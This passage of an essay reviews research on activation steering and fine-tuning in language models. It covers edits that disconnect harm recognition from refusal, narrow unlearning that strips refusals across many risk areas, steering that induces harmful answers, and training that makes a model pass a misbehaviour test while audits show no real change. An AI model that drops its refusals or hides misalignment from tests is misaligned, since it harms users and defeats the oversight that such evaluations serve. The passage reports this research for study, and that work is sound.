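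The method is much worse at predicting the size of effects. It flagged only 18 to 23 per cent of the largest effects, though it got the sign right for at least 90 per cent of those. An engineer who already had a table of measured effects could find the large ones more reliably by noting which behaviours usually change a lot, whatever someone steers.

Most of the error seems to come from the probes. Replacing the estimate from W with the real change in activations helped little, but refitting the probes to data from steering experiments raised the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects from 0.33–0.45 to 0.65–0.70. A probe that detects a behaviour in ordinary text can evidently give wrong readings on steered activations, and a probe for "diamond" could do the same after an edit to the diamond agent.

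The scores are also uncertain. A second language model's scores mostly matched the judge's. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the agreement met the researchers' own standard for only four behaviours.

### Looking for the least disruptive edit

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, try to reduce side effects by choosing a better edit. Their method, COAST, starts with an activation h and a steering direction d, both of length 1. The engineer decides how far along d the edited activation x should lie, which fixes d·x at some number α. Many activations of length 1 meet this condition, and COAST looks for the one with the smallest value of

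(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

Nguyen and colleagues call this quantity *collateral damage*. They calculate the matrix Σ from the model's activations on ordinary text, so that moving an activation counts for more along directions that the model uses often. If every direction counted equally, the best edit would be the one made by Slerp, an older method that rotates h straight towards d.

Suppose h is (0, 0.6, 0.8), d is (1, 0, 0) and α is 0.6. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If a change along the second axis does nine times as much damage as an equal change along the third, the damage is 9 × 0.12² + 0.16², or about 0.16, leaving out the change along d, which is the same for every candidate. The least damaging choice is roughly (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), which changes the second coordinate less and the third more, and does damage of about 0.07.

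That could be bad for a goal. Ordinary text seldom involves diamonds, so the agent's diamond direction might well be one that COAST gives little weight, like the third axis. COAST would then disturb it more than Slerp does. The general version of the method lets an engineer give a concept extra weight, but the engineer has to know which direction the goal depends on.

COAST's experimental gains over Slerp are small. Across four models, its average accuracy on general tests differed from Slerp's by −0.25 to +0.33 percentage points, and the rate at which steering had its intended effect differed by −0.7 to +2.1 points. Both methods preserve the activation's length, whereas simply adding the steering direction changes it and did far more damage to accuracy in some comparisons. Preserving length may therefore matter more than the weighting by Σ.

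Nguyen and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six tests. But they got this result by varying the steering strength. Stronger steering increases the damage score and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the size of an edit would probably have correlated with accuracy too.

### Recognising harm without refusing

An edit can also leave a concept intact but stop the model acting on it. Earlier researchers had found a refusal direction, which makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that this direction mostly doesn't represent harm.

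The researchers compared activations at two points in the prompt, the end of the user's request and the end of the fixed text that follows it. At the first point, activations for harmful requests the model accepted resembled those for harmful requests it refused. By the second, they were more like those for harmless requests it accepted. The model seems to represent whether a request is harmful and then, slightly later, whether it will refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

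Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test on which the two would have different effects. They asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a request could cause harm. In one example, the request is about making a cake and the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No".

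The unchanged "No" isn't strong evidence on its own, because the refusal direction might favour words like "no". The paper's other example is stronger evidence. When asked whether a dangerous request could cause harm, the model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have reinforced the "Certainly". Instead, it apparently promoted a word the model uses in refusals.

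Training can also separate a model's judgement of harm from its refusal. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal judgement of harm barely changed. A detector that read this kind of judgement from Qwen2's activations correctly identified 75 per cent of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful requests. Later work suggests the separation isn't limited to older models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, and *HARC* (2026) proposes coupling the two directions to make safety training more robust.

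For the diamond agent, the equivalent would be an edit that leaves every score unchanged but disconnects the scores from the part that collects stones. The agent would still give a cut diamond 1.4 and tell it from glass, but it would collect neither. This differs from the emptied goal that follows an erasure, because the agent has dropped the goal but can still recognise what it used to pursue. On a causal or functional theory of reference, its concept is still about diamonds. A conceptual role theorist could reply that prompting the agent to collect diamonds was part of what made it that concept.

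It is less clear that a language model drops a goal when it stops refusing. It may have aimed to prevent harm, or it may only have learned to produce certain phrases after certain requests. The dangerous-request example fits the second possibility better, since a system trying to prevent harm would have no reason to deny that there was any harm.

### Narrow changes that weaken refusals elsewhere

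Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions are more alike across kinds of risk than harmfulness directions are. They suggest this may be why narrow fine-tuning can make a model less safe in general, because training in one area could weaken a refusal signal that the other areas share.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, provide some evidence for this. They trained two models with about seven billion parameters each to stop refusing requests in a single area, then measured refusals in six others. The table shows the percentage of requests refused before and after they targeted the area labelled "safety":

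| Kind of request | Mistral before | Mistral after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 18.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 13.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 7.0 |
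| Harmless requests | 42.0 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 10.5 |

General knowledge scores fell by about one point in Mistral and hardly at all in Qwen, so the models hadn't just become less competent. Qwen also stopped refusing most of the harmless requests it used to turn down (last row), as we'd expect if it had lost some of a general tendency to refuse. If its concept of harm had narrowed instead, we'd have less reason to expect the mistaken refusals to disappear too.

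The effects spread unevenly. In Mistral, targeting safety lowered cybersecurity refusals by 57 percentage points, but targeting cybersecurity lowered safety refusals by only 30. Mushtaq and colleagues link this to overlap in an early layer, where the safety direction resembled the activations for every other area, while the cybersecurity direction mainly resembled those for safety. They may be right, but they edited only two areas, and Ong and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on overlap to predict how an edit's effects will spread.

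Including examples of proper refusals from the other areas in the same training restored some of the lost refusals. In Mistral, the cybersecurity refusal rate rose to 69.5 per cent, slightly above its original level, but the bias refusal rate recovered only to 56.5 per cent.

Steering can have similar effects. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested steering directions derived from models narrowly trained on insecure code. On two sets of harmful requests, six unsteered models gave coherent harmful answers at most 4.3 per cent of the time. With steering, they did so 11 to 62 per cent of the time, and in every comparison the rate was higher than for a model that had itself been given the narrow training. Directions derived from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so the effect depended on the content of the training.

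At moderate strength, one steered model gave coherent harmful answers to 37 per cent of requests. At the highest strength, the rate fell to zero because the model had become too incompetent to give a harmful answer. Just 4 of its 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the drop doesn't show that the model had become safe again.

Both papers use the term emergent misalignment, but they mainly measured compliance. Betley and colleagues introduced the term for models that gave malicious answers to open-ended questions, including when nobody had asked for anything harmful. Cao and colleagues note that such a model may still refuse direct requests for harm. A model that answers every harmful request may only be trying to do what users ask, and its goal of helping them could still refer to the same thing as before. To show that it had acquired a harmful goal, researchers would need to see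 it work towards harm that no user had requested.

Cao and colleagues also mention work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, who added a penalty to fine-tuning so that it could teach a narrow behaviour without causing broad misalignment. The penalty was based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used to compare world models. The method's success would suggest that broad misalignment isn't inevitable, although an engineer has to anticipate it to train against it.

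### Training that spreads too little

AI developers' attempts to change a model's behaviour also often change less than they intended. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's language model, have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

An experiment that Anthropic described in May 2026 shows why this is easy to miss. Researchers trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test of misbehaviour. The model then misbehaved less on the test, but separate automated audits found no improvement. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, generalised better, even though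 these texts looked very different from the test.

Suppose the diamond agent starts collecting glass, and its owner trains it on trays of stones in a workshop until it leaves the glass alone. The agent might have recovered its old goal, or it might have learned only to ignore glass on trays. The owner couldn't tell which by using more trays, and would have to test the agent somewhere else, such as on the hillside.

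Training that spreads too little can look like a complete success, whereas the loss of refusals in Qwen was easy to see across several kinds of request. Looking inside the model may help. A related reason to read activations directly, according to Lindsey, is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their outputs and written reasoning may reveal less about why they act as they do. An engineer could check whether glass still scores above the diamond agent's threshold when there is no tray. If it does, the training has taught the agent when to leave glass behind but has not changed what it counts as a diamond.
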